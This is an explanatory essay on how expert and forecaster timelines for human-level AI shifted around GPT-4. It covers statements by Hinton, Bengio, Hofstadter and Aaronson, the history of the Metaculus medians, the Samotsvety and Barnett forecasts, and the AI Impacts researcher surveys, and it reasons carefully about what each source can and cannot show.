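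*The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Geoffrey Hinton was still saying that beings much smarter than people would arrive soon. He gave a range of 3 to 10 years on the American programme Firing Line, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). That range starts in the same year as his April 2025 estimate but ends eight years earlier. His dates hardly moved in the two years after GPT-4, and his next substantial revision came when much more capable models existed.

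### Bengio and the missing piece

Bengio's change of mind is more closely connected to GPT-4. In August 2023, he described the stages of that change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had previously thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", and that it would probably use methods quite different from current ones. In a 2017 talk, he told his audience to set aside their fears because machines were still very far from understanding the world as well as a two-year-old does.

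When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found inputs that produced incoherent answers. This suggested to him that it was still far from what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. But within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and could, more often than not, pass for human in conversation, which he had not expected for decades. They also at least appeared to reason in most cases. When GPT-4 arrived, he saw clear progress on system 2 abilities.

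He thought GPT-4 probably had the same basic design as earlier models, with more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This troubled him because he and others had argued in their papers that system 2 abilities needed ingredients that current models lacked. If GPT-4 had improved at reasoning without those ingredients, the remaining gap was smaller than he had believed. He had also been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might close it. He therefore changed his estimate from "decades to centuries" to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

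Bengio said only that GPT-4 probably had no new design principle, since OpenAI had not published the details. The New Statesman, which interviewed him in June, stated as fact that GPT-4's improvement came purely from scaling. If OpenAI had found an important new method, Bengio's conclusion would be weaker, because GPT-4 would be less of a guide to what ordinary scaling could do.

He still did not believe that scaling suffices. He told the New Statesman that he had a "pretty good idea of what's missing" and that it might take just a few years to improve the models dramatically. His position was close to that of Anna, the imaginary researcher with a short timeline who doubted that scaling suffices. GPT-4 gave him a reason to think it more likely that scaling suffices, since scaling had apparently achieved something he had thought it could not. But his short timeline depended on somebody finding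 the missing piece, which he hoped his own research might provide.

His confidence is harder to justify than the direction of his update. If "decades to centuries" meant a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, then reaching 90 percent would require evidence 81 times as probable if human-level AI arrives by 2043 as if it does not. Starting from 30 percent, the evidence would still have to be 21 times as probable. Yet it is easy to imagine language models becoming fluent by 2023 and then taking half a century to acquire lasting memory or reliable planning.

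The progress of Bengio's own research gave him evidence that his readers lacked. That could justify part of the difference, but researchers are often optimistic about their own projects, and the essay does not describe the work in enough detail for readers to judge it. He may also have decided that his old estimate was careless. He wrote that AI's dangers had long seemed so remote that he looked the other way, and he warned that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

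His later work supports the view that something was still missing. In 2025 he helped write a numerical definition of AGI, under which even GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. His estimated range can't be checked yet because it begins in August 2028.

### Hofstadter and Aaronson

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, guessed in his best-known book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He was still dismissive of language models in June 2022, when he wrote in The Economist about nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. They asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 gave a date.

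In a podcast interview from the end of June 2023, Douglas Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity behind. He was torn between expecting this in five years, expecting it in 20 and having no idea. This was among the most dramatic reversals of the year, but little of it concerned GPT-4. Hofstadter was reacting to the overall acceleration of AI, which he described as a series of shocks that began with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and continued with programs that played Go, translated between languages and answered difficult questions. In The Atlantic that July, he was scathing about GPT-4's output. A reader had asked the model to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he found the result false and full of clichés.

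Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, changed his mind before ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out. In a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, he had said that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, written in December 2023, Aaronson says that he "updated, hard" sometime during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. People were then telling him that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. He later took a position at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety.

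Aaronson changed his belief about how much scaling could achieve, though he gave no new date for AGI. By his account, neither he nor Yudkowsky had foreseen what scaling would achieve, and Yudkowsky had instead expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. But Aaronson did not conclude that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. Many of his colleagues expected language models to plateau when developers ran out of internet text, and he wrote that he did not know whether they were right.

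He also doubted that he could have predicted the progress, even with hindsight, because nobody understood deep learning well enough to say which abilities would appear at which scale. But he did think he had handled his ignorance badly. He had said that human-level AI might take thousands of years, believing that this was as uncertain as he could be. He had demanded evidence only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and had assumed without evidence that the present would continue. Somebody who has no idea whether AI will take 10 years or 1,000 should give the near dates some weight. One way to do this is to treat each tenfold range from 1 year to 10,000 years as equally likely, which gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within 10 years.

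### How the alarm spread

Two open letters brought these researchers' concerns to people who had not followed the debate. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the first in late March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that about 1,400 technology leaders signed it around that time. The total had passed 27,000 by the time Brown wrote *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, an account of Hinton's conference talk in May.

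Bengio signed the letter and Hinton did not, although they were about equally alarmed. Hinton thought China would continue even if Americans stopped. Whether a researcher signed was therefore a poor guide to when they expected AGI. The letter may also have strengthened the impression that GPT-4 was what had changed experts' minds, because it used GPT-4 as the limit for the pause.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the other letter, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The letter contained no date for AGI and no position on scaling, so people with very different expectations could agree with it.

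Hinton's departure from Google had at least as much influence. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who also advised DeepMind, told Toronto Life that Hinton's warning was a "thunderclap" for scientists, regulators and the public. Clune said that people rarely see someone change sides, and that Hinton was the most influential person in the field.

### How much the testimony is worth

Clune's remark explains why these statements attracted so much attention and why they are a poor sample of expert opinion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prominent researchers changed their minds dramatically and the other 950 hardly at all. If reporters interview 40 people from each group, half of the people interviewed will have changed their minds dramatically, although only 5 percent of the researchers did.

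Several researchers who commented on Aaronson's essay had been surprised, but they drew different conclusions. Ernest Davis, Marcus's colleague, admitted that even in 2019 he had not foreseen the boom in generative AI, but he put the chance of AI causing an apocalypse within 200 years at less than 1 percent. The physicist Mark Srednicki had seen nothing to suggest that human-level AI was close. Misha Belkin, who later co-wrote the *Nature* essay claiming that AGI had arrived, said that the theory of machine learning had seemed to rule out such progress by any method for the foreseeable future. He concluded that researchers had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Peter Norvig had long thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions were wildly optimistic, but he noticed that they had been more accurate than his own and was leaning towards Kurzweil's view.

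Hinton's accounts of his old estimate also differ. He gave it as 20 to 50 years in March 2023 and as 30 to 50 years or longer in May, while a remark he made in 2015 had implied at least 55. He also gave interviewers different reasons for changing his mind, including PaLM's explanation of a joke, his work on energy use and GPT-4's performance. All of these may have contributed, but it is hard to tell in retrospect how much each one did. His surprise is harder to measure than that of the 2022 benchmark forecasters, who wrote down their numbers beforehand, because it depends on his memory of what he used to believe.

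Journalists can also introduce errors. A BBC headline in May 2023 reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and the New Statesman repeated it. Bengio wrote in his August essay that he had never said this. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers around the idea of doing good.

The researchers also influenced one another. Hinton said that his conversation with Grosse encouraged him to leave Google and speak out. Bengio was in touch with Hinton, and in his essay he credits a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May for the argument about digital learning. Both men gave a range of 5 to 20 years. Bengio may have reached his independently, and he held it with far more confidence, but the two ranges can't be assumed to be independent. Another researcher's estimate also affected Hinton in 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,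 told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of people losing control of AI within three years. Hinton said he found this worrying because he had been thinking of something closer to ten, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026).

There are still good reasons to take the statements seriously. Bengio wrote that it was painful to consider that he might have contributed to something very destructive, and Hinton gave up a senior position at Google, though he also said that at 75 he was ready to retire. People do not usually say such things about their life's work without meaning them. Hinton's motive is less clear, because he had defended neural networks for decades against colleagues who thought they would never work, and their success proved him right. Even if both researchers had sincerely changed their minds, they could have been wrong.

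The researchers' statements are most useful where they drew on knowledge the public didn't have. Hinton worked at Google when most people couldn't use PaLM, and he had tried brain-like learning himself and found that it did worse. Bengio had unpublished work on the system 2 (deliberate reasoning) gap. Their reactions to GPT-4 are less informative because anyone with a paid subscription could by then test it themselves, for example with a puzzle about painting rooms.

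## How forecasting platforms and individual forecasters moved

Hinton and Bengio recalled their old estimates after they had changed their minds, whereas the forecasting website Metaculus keeps a dated record of its users' forecasts. Users can revise their forecasts at any time and earn points for accuracy once the outcome is clear. The site combines their forecasts into one. Two of its questions are about AGI, and press reports often confuse them.

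### Two questions about AGI

Both questions ask when somebody will publicly announce a single AI system that meets every criterion on a list. The weak question, about "weakly general AI", lists things that a typical college-educated person can do easily. The system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human) at the standard of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

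The strong question is about the "first general AI system". According to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions. It also needs expertise in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble something complicated from instructions.

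Metaculus contributed to the confusion by once running the weak question under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published shortly after GPT-4's release, explains both questions correctly, but its headline gives only the weak question's date, which was almost six years earlier than the strong question's.

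### When the medians fell

The table gives the median of the combined forecast, the date by which the users thought there was an even chance of success.

| When users made the forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2022, after PaLM | 2036 | – |
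| 24 March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 30 December 2024 | October 2026 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The weak question's median had already swung widely before anyone outside OpenAI knew of GPT-4. Three months after the GPT-3 paper, it was 2032. By October 2021 it had risen by fifteen years, perhaps partly because no successor to GPT-3 had appeared. It fell by six years in spring 2022, around the time Google published PaLM, and by another ten over the following year, during which Minerva, ChatGPT and finally GPT-4 came out.

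The figures for 24 March come from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), a short post published ten days after GPT-4's release, which suggested that the new dates might be the "fire alarm" for AGI. A commenter, Gabe M, plotted the strong question's whole history, which showed the predicted date moving later throughout 2021 and then becoming much earlier. Another commenter, dsj, thought this sharp change had come in early 2022, about a year before GPT-4's release, and that the forecast had since been roughly flat or had moved gradually earlier, with a lot of noise.

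Branwen placed the turning point in December 2021 and was puzzled that he could think of no event that month to explain it. If the break had come in February 2022 or later, he could have pointed to Chinchilla, PaLM or Gato, a DeepMind system that used one network for games, conversation and controlling a robot arm. In reply, dsj pointed out that the data were too noisy to identify the month. The Decoder's figures suggest a later date than Branwen's. If the median was still at mid-2057 about a year before the spring of 2023, most of the fall came after March 2022, as did PaLM and Gato.

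The expected date moved closer on four of six Metaculus questions after GPT-4's release, according to a reader of Robert_AIZI's post who read the values off the graphs. GPT-4 probably contributed to the fall, but it can't have caused most of the drop on the strong question, which happened a year earlier.

Gabe M also tried extending the trend. In a straight line fitted to all the strong question's forecasts, the expected date moved 5.5 years earlier per year and would meet the present on 9 October 2025. In a line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022, it moved 16 years earlier per year. Because the present also advances one year per year, the gap was closing at 17 years per year. With about ten years left, AGI would arrive in about seven months, and Gabe M's calculation gave 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without AGI, and the median is still in 2032. As dsj warned, the choice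 of line can determine the conclusion, and a single sharp revision followed by a plateau is not a trend that can be extended.

### Changing participants

The median forecast can fall without anyone changing their mind if new forecasters expect AGI sooner than existing ones. The weak question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020 and 747 by the spring of 2023. During one month in the spring of 2022, the number grew from 284 to 354.

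The published median doesn't separate the effect of newcomers joining from the effect of established users revising their forecasts. Suppose each person names one year, and all 70 newcomers name years earlier than the new median. The median of 354 forecasts falls between the 177th and 178th, and 70 of the forecasts before it are from newcomers, so it lies at about the 107th of the original 284, which is the old group's 38th percentile. If that percentile was 2036 and the old group's median was 2042, the newcomers alone would account for the whole six-year drop. Nothing suggests the newcomers were that uniform, and many established users surely revised their forecasts too, but people who join a question during a wave of excitement are probably more excited than average.

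The scoring system also does little to discipline AGI forecasts, because someone who forecasts AGI in 2057 may never find out how well they did, unlike someone who forecasts next year's benchmark scores. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaking foundation, assessed Metaculus' forecasts on 111 AI questions, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. It cited an earlier analysis of 64 questions that had found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Accuracy on such questions is relevant, but their horizons ran only from six months to a little over six years.

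The site's AGI forecasts also looked inconsistent with one another. In March 2023, the median forecast on a third question was that the first superintelligence would arrive 42.6 months after weakly general AI. Christopher King, commenting on Chris_Leong's post, objected that the medians for weak and strong general AI were further apart than that, even though superintelligence should not arrive before strong general AI.

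These forecasts can be consistent, because the difference between two median dates can be larger than the median gap between the dates. For example, a forecaster might consider three scenarios equally likely. Weak and strong AI arrive in 2025 and 2028 in the first, 2026 and 2040 in the second, and 2030 and 2033 in the third. The median dates are 2026 and 2033, seven years apart, but the median gap is only three years. Subtracting one headline date from the other therefore doesn't reliably give the median gap.

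### What became of the 2023 dates

The weak question was still open in July 2026, after the median forecast of January 2026 had passed. A single miss proves little, since a well-calibrated median should turn out too early half the time. It is more striking that the median kept moving later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 14 October 2026 at the end of 2024. Eight months later the median was 19 April 2027, with a quarter of the probability after June 2030. By late July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions gave 23 August 2028. The median was therefore just over two years away in the summer of 2026, compared with just under three years away in the spring of 2023.

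Models improved a lot in those three years, so the delay is probably due more to the question's criteria than to slow progress. Developers gain little from getting one system to pass a particular chatbot test, an exam with restricted training data and a 1980s video game. The question could therefore stay open for years after a highly capable system exists.

The opposite failure is also possible, because a developer might assemble a system that meets every criterion but can do little else. Manifold, where people bet play money, had a small market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Bettors there gave a 76 percent chance that the system that resolves the harder question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The concern is reasonable, but the figure means little because the market had very few participants and depends on one person's judgement.

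The median forecast on the strong question has hardly moved. It was October 2031 in the spring of 2023, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. Metaculus users who had seen three more years of progress gave almost the same date as those who had just seen GPT-4. This suggests that, on average, they did not come to see the spring 2023 forecast as an overreaction.

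### Samotsvety's baseline

The forecasting group Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch and seven weeks before GPT-4's release. Its definition of AGI was a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5 percent for general knowledge who could also consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) published the estimates of eight members:

| | Average | Range among members |
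|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 31% | 20% to 40% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44% to 75% |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2041 | 2034 to 2060 |

In late 2022 the group gave AGI a 32 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Its new estimates imply roughly 50 percent by the same date, an increase that happened in a few months and without GPT-4.

Samotsvety's reasons were that its members had spent time with the latest systems, had seen other people build applications with them, and knew that Microsoft was discussing a new investment of billions in OpenAI. They had also thought about the subject for longer and were relying less on very general methods such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success purely from the number of failures so far. If each of the 67 years from 1956 to 2023 counts as a failure to build AGI, the chance of success within the next m years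 is m / (68 + m), which gives 9 percent by 2030 and 28 percent by 2050. Switching from that rule to a year-by-year account of AI progress may by itself make a forecaster's date much earlier.

The group's good record came mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolved within a year, so it isn't strong evidence of skill at predicting AGI. But the January forecast is a useful baseline. These eight forecasters already gave AGI almost a one in three chance of arriving by 2030 before GPT-4's release, which counts against the claim that GPT-4 convinced forecasters AGI might be close.

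### Barnett's lost bet

Matthew Barnett, who had expected GPT-4 to be about as large an advance as GPT-3, left an unusually full record of his reasoning. In April 2022 an anonymous post claimed there was more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against such views. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by a set date:

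- a score above 80 percent on every MMLU subject
- a training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion
- a score above 90 percent on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80 percent on competition-level programming problems
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

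Two people accepted bets with Barnett and Besiroglu. One put up $500 against their $500 for the start of 2026, and the other put up $1,500 against their $500 for the start of 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25 percent chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it. Commenters pointed out that he could have accepted those odds while agreeing with much of the post he was disputing.

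That summer, after Minerva's score on MATH, Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. He had also downloaded the dataset and found that many of the problems were routine. He took this mostly as a discovery about the benchmark, so he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years.

The larger change came before GPT-4. *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), written five days after ChatGPT's launch, gave a median of 2047 for "transformative" AI, down from around 2070. Barnett defined this as AI that raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or has an effect of similar importance. He had thought language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the result, but his experience with them, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that this was a weaker barrier than he had believed. He blamed his "own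 prior state of ignorance" rather than crediting new abilities in the model, explaining in the comments that he had never been good at writing prompts for GPT-3 and had underestimated it.

Another reason was a quantitative model he had built, which gave a median of 2037. He had also underestimated the returns to scaling and how quickly companies might increase their training budgets, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, instead of the 20 he had expected before. Finally, he had noticed almost everyone else moving to earlier dates, and thought he should follow even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

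Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, but the release does not seem to have prompted his explanation, which he appears to have posted earlier, in the early hours of 14 March. He concluded in it that almost all of the milestones were easier than he had realised. For example, spending on computing power only had to follow its existing trend for another three and a half years. The dishwashing robot was the one prediction he still defended. GPT-4's average of 86.4 percent on MMLU was not enough to show that it had met the bet's MMLU milestone, which required more than 80 percent in each of the 57 subjects.

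After Barnett conceded, a reader argued that he should accept the anonymous post's timeline because his bet had failed to refute it. That would follow only if the milestones were much more likely to be reached if AGI was near, and Barnett had just explained that they were likely to be reached anyway. He said his median for transformative AI was still 2047, as it had been in December. He added that if AGI only meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years.

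### Three forecasters in November 2023

Eight months after GPT-4's release, people who had studied AI timelines for hundreds of hours still disagreed by decades. *AI Timelines* is a written conversation between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI). Each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

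All three had seen GPT-4, and they largely agreed about what it could do. Much of their disagreement was about whether the date of AGI depends mainly on how much computing power it requires and when developers will have that much. In this framework, better algorithms reduce the computing power required. Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that he would look back in 30 years and say the framework had captured most of what mattered. If so, he would largely agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

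His median follows from averaging the two cases. Suppose the framework, if right, gives an 80 percent chance of success within 40 years. Then for the overall chance to be 50 percent, the chance if it is wrong must be 20 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Erdil took scaling seriously despite his late date. He gave it an even chance of being the main route to AGI, and his extra decades came from the possibility that it wasn't. He had also been highly surprised by reports that GPT-4 was essentially unable to play noughts and crosses, and he expected such odd weaknesses to keep future systems from replacing people throughout the economy.

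Cotra changed her mind about how advanced AI would be built as well as when. In 2019 and 2020 she saw large language models plus some "tinkering" as one of several possible routes. By 2023 she saw this route as closer to "the default", and she called that change the biggest adjustment in her updated timeline. She still thought the models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples, so she believed developers would need more scale or more engineering than Kokotajlo expected. Useful products had also arrived later than she once expected.

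Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether AI would reach the 99 percent threshold within the next few years, while developers could still increase computing power quickly by spending more. She put the chance at about 25 percent, and he thought it was more likely than not. Cotra remarked that going from 25 to 50 percent takes only one "bit" of evidence, which is hard to argue about. It actually takes about 1.6 bits, because moving the odds from 1:3 to 1:1 requires a likelihood ratio of 3. Her point still holds, since a modest difference in how two people read the same evidence can separate their medians by nearly a decade.

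Cotra later shortened her timeline again, mainly because the models that followed GPT-4 had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a person a few hours.

### Patel's odds on scaling

The Metaculus medians don't separate people who expect larger models to become AGI from people who expect a new invention to produce it in the same year. Explicit probabilities that scaling will produce AGI are rare. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published one in December 2023 in *Will scaling work?*, which sets out the arguments as a debate between an imaginary believer and skeptic. He gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the skeptic was right that language models and anything like them would fail.

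His skeptic argued mainly that there is too little text to train on. By one rough extrapolation, a model reliable enough to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 operations of training, some 4.5 billion times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of data grows with the square root of the computing power, so the model would need about 67,000 times as much data. That is close to the skeptic's claim that developers have 100,000 times too little text.

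The believer replied that models could generate their own training data. Once a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of a hundred, developers can reward that attempt, and the success rate should rise until the model can solve harder problems. Patel accepted that nobody had publicly shown this working at scale, and he thought scaling was in serious trouble if this method failed.

GPT-4 mattered to him because believers in scaling had expected roughly this kind of progress. One can always explain its performance afterwards as the work of an enormous lookup table, he wrote, but none of the skeptics had said beforehand that a lookup table would get that far. He was in effect arguing that GPT-4 was more probable if scaling works than if it doesn't, which is the right kind of argument for changing one's mind about scaling. But the strength of this evidence is hard to quantify without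 a firm prediction from the believers for 2023.

Even Patel's 70 percent only approximates the probability that scaling suffices. It includes better algorithms, and if those involve a fundamentally new idea, his confidence in scaling alone would be lower. It also has a deadline, so scaling that succeeds in 2045 fits neither outcome. AGI by an entirely different route doesn't fit either one. The notes to a later appearance on the Limitless Podcast list his estimate as a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, without specifying a method. The lower figure could therefore reflect less confidence in scaling or just a later expected date.

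## What surveys of researchers show

Patel chose to publish his odds, and Metaculus users choose whether to forecast. A survey sent to everyone who has published at the main AI conferences is less likely to draw responses only from people who want to publicize their views. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of milestones, ran one in the summer of 2022 and another in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so these two surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of what researchers expected.

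### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The first survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August 2022. It went to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It repeated almost all the questions from a 2016 survey.

For the second survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted authors from six venues instead of two and offered each of them $50. They received 2,778 responses, about four times as many as in 2022. The response rate was 15 percent of the working email addresses.

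The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider when this would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Half of the respondents named the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast is the average:

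F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the typical respondent's date. If four researchers in ten give HLMI a 95 percent chance by 2047 and the other six give it 20 percent, the average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. The headline date would then be 2047, although most of the researchers think HLMI is unlikely by that year.

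A smaller group answered a similar question about the full automation of labour, meaning the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows results from all four surveys in the series, including one from December 2024.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
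| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and some sources use that figure. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date by a year.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months. The date for full automation moved by 48 years over that same 14-month period. For both HLMI and full automation, the remaining wait shrank by a little over a third. Expectations about specific skills changed less. Of the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were already expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move.

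Other answers hardly changed. In both years the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answers about whether HLMI would soon lead to explosive technological progress also stayed the same. If the alarm of spring 2023 had just made researchers' answers more dramatic, these answers should have changed too.

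### Why similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey, the predicted date for full automation was 69 years later than the date for HLMI. But a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, lists the questions about HLMI and full automation as different ways of asking for one prediction.

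Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap but offered several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

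The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. Someone who has just thought of a difficult case will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who has considered "every task" only in the abstract. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap.

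The 2023 survey's question about HLMI covered every task, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a weaker definition, under which machines need only match a typical human in most professions. An early date would be natural under that definition, so the gap looks less strange than it was.

Forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they did not know which was more accurate. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, so the difference between the versions cannot explain the change from 2022.

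A single date from these surveys, such as the widely quoted 2047, is therefore a weak guide to when researchers expect human-level AI. The change between surveys is more informative, because both wordings stayed almost the same and both gave earlier dates in the later survey. Grace admitted in 2022 that her headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the 2023 data and published his code, which *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends for trying other ways of combining the answers.

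### How much of the change GPT-4 explains

Too much happened between the surveys to attribute the change to GPT-4. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot, GPT-4, Google's Bard and two versions of Anthropic's Claude all came out after the summer of 2022, as did the two open letters on AI risk. A survey in January or February 2023 would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, but AI Impacts did not run one. Samotsvety and Barnett had both moved their forecasts earlier by that January, and many researchers may have done the same.

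The surveys also questioned different people each time, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. A survey from late 2019 shows why this matters. Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that their full sample gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2060. A small group who had also taken part in the 2016 survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

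Adding four venues in 2023 could also have produced an apparent shift. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, whose opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Geography is another possible source of error, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. But even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would have moved the date by only about two years.

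Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If those who expected early dates were more likely to take part, the survey's forecasts would be too early. To limit this problem, AI Impacts kept the invitation vague about the topic, paid respondents and sent many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias. People who expect a lot from AI may also be more likely to work on it, which could make the forecasts too early in every survey but would not explain a sudden change in 2023.

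The forecast date for HLMI moved again in the fourth survey, to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (about 10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them. GPT-4 was 21 months old when the researchers answered, so later models probably account for most of the further five-year shift, unless many researchers were slow to react to earlier models.

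Portfolio also reports a warning from AI Impacts that its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. Those companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If their staff expect AGI earlier than academics do, the survey will increasingly give a later date than the field as a whole expects.

### An attempt to resolve disagreement in spring 2023

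The surveys measure how a field's average view changes. In April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, examined what happens when people with opposite views study the same evidence together. The study followed up on the institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade one another.

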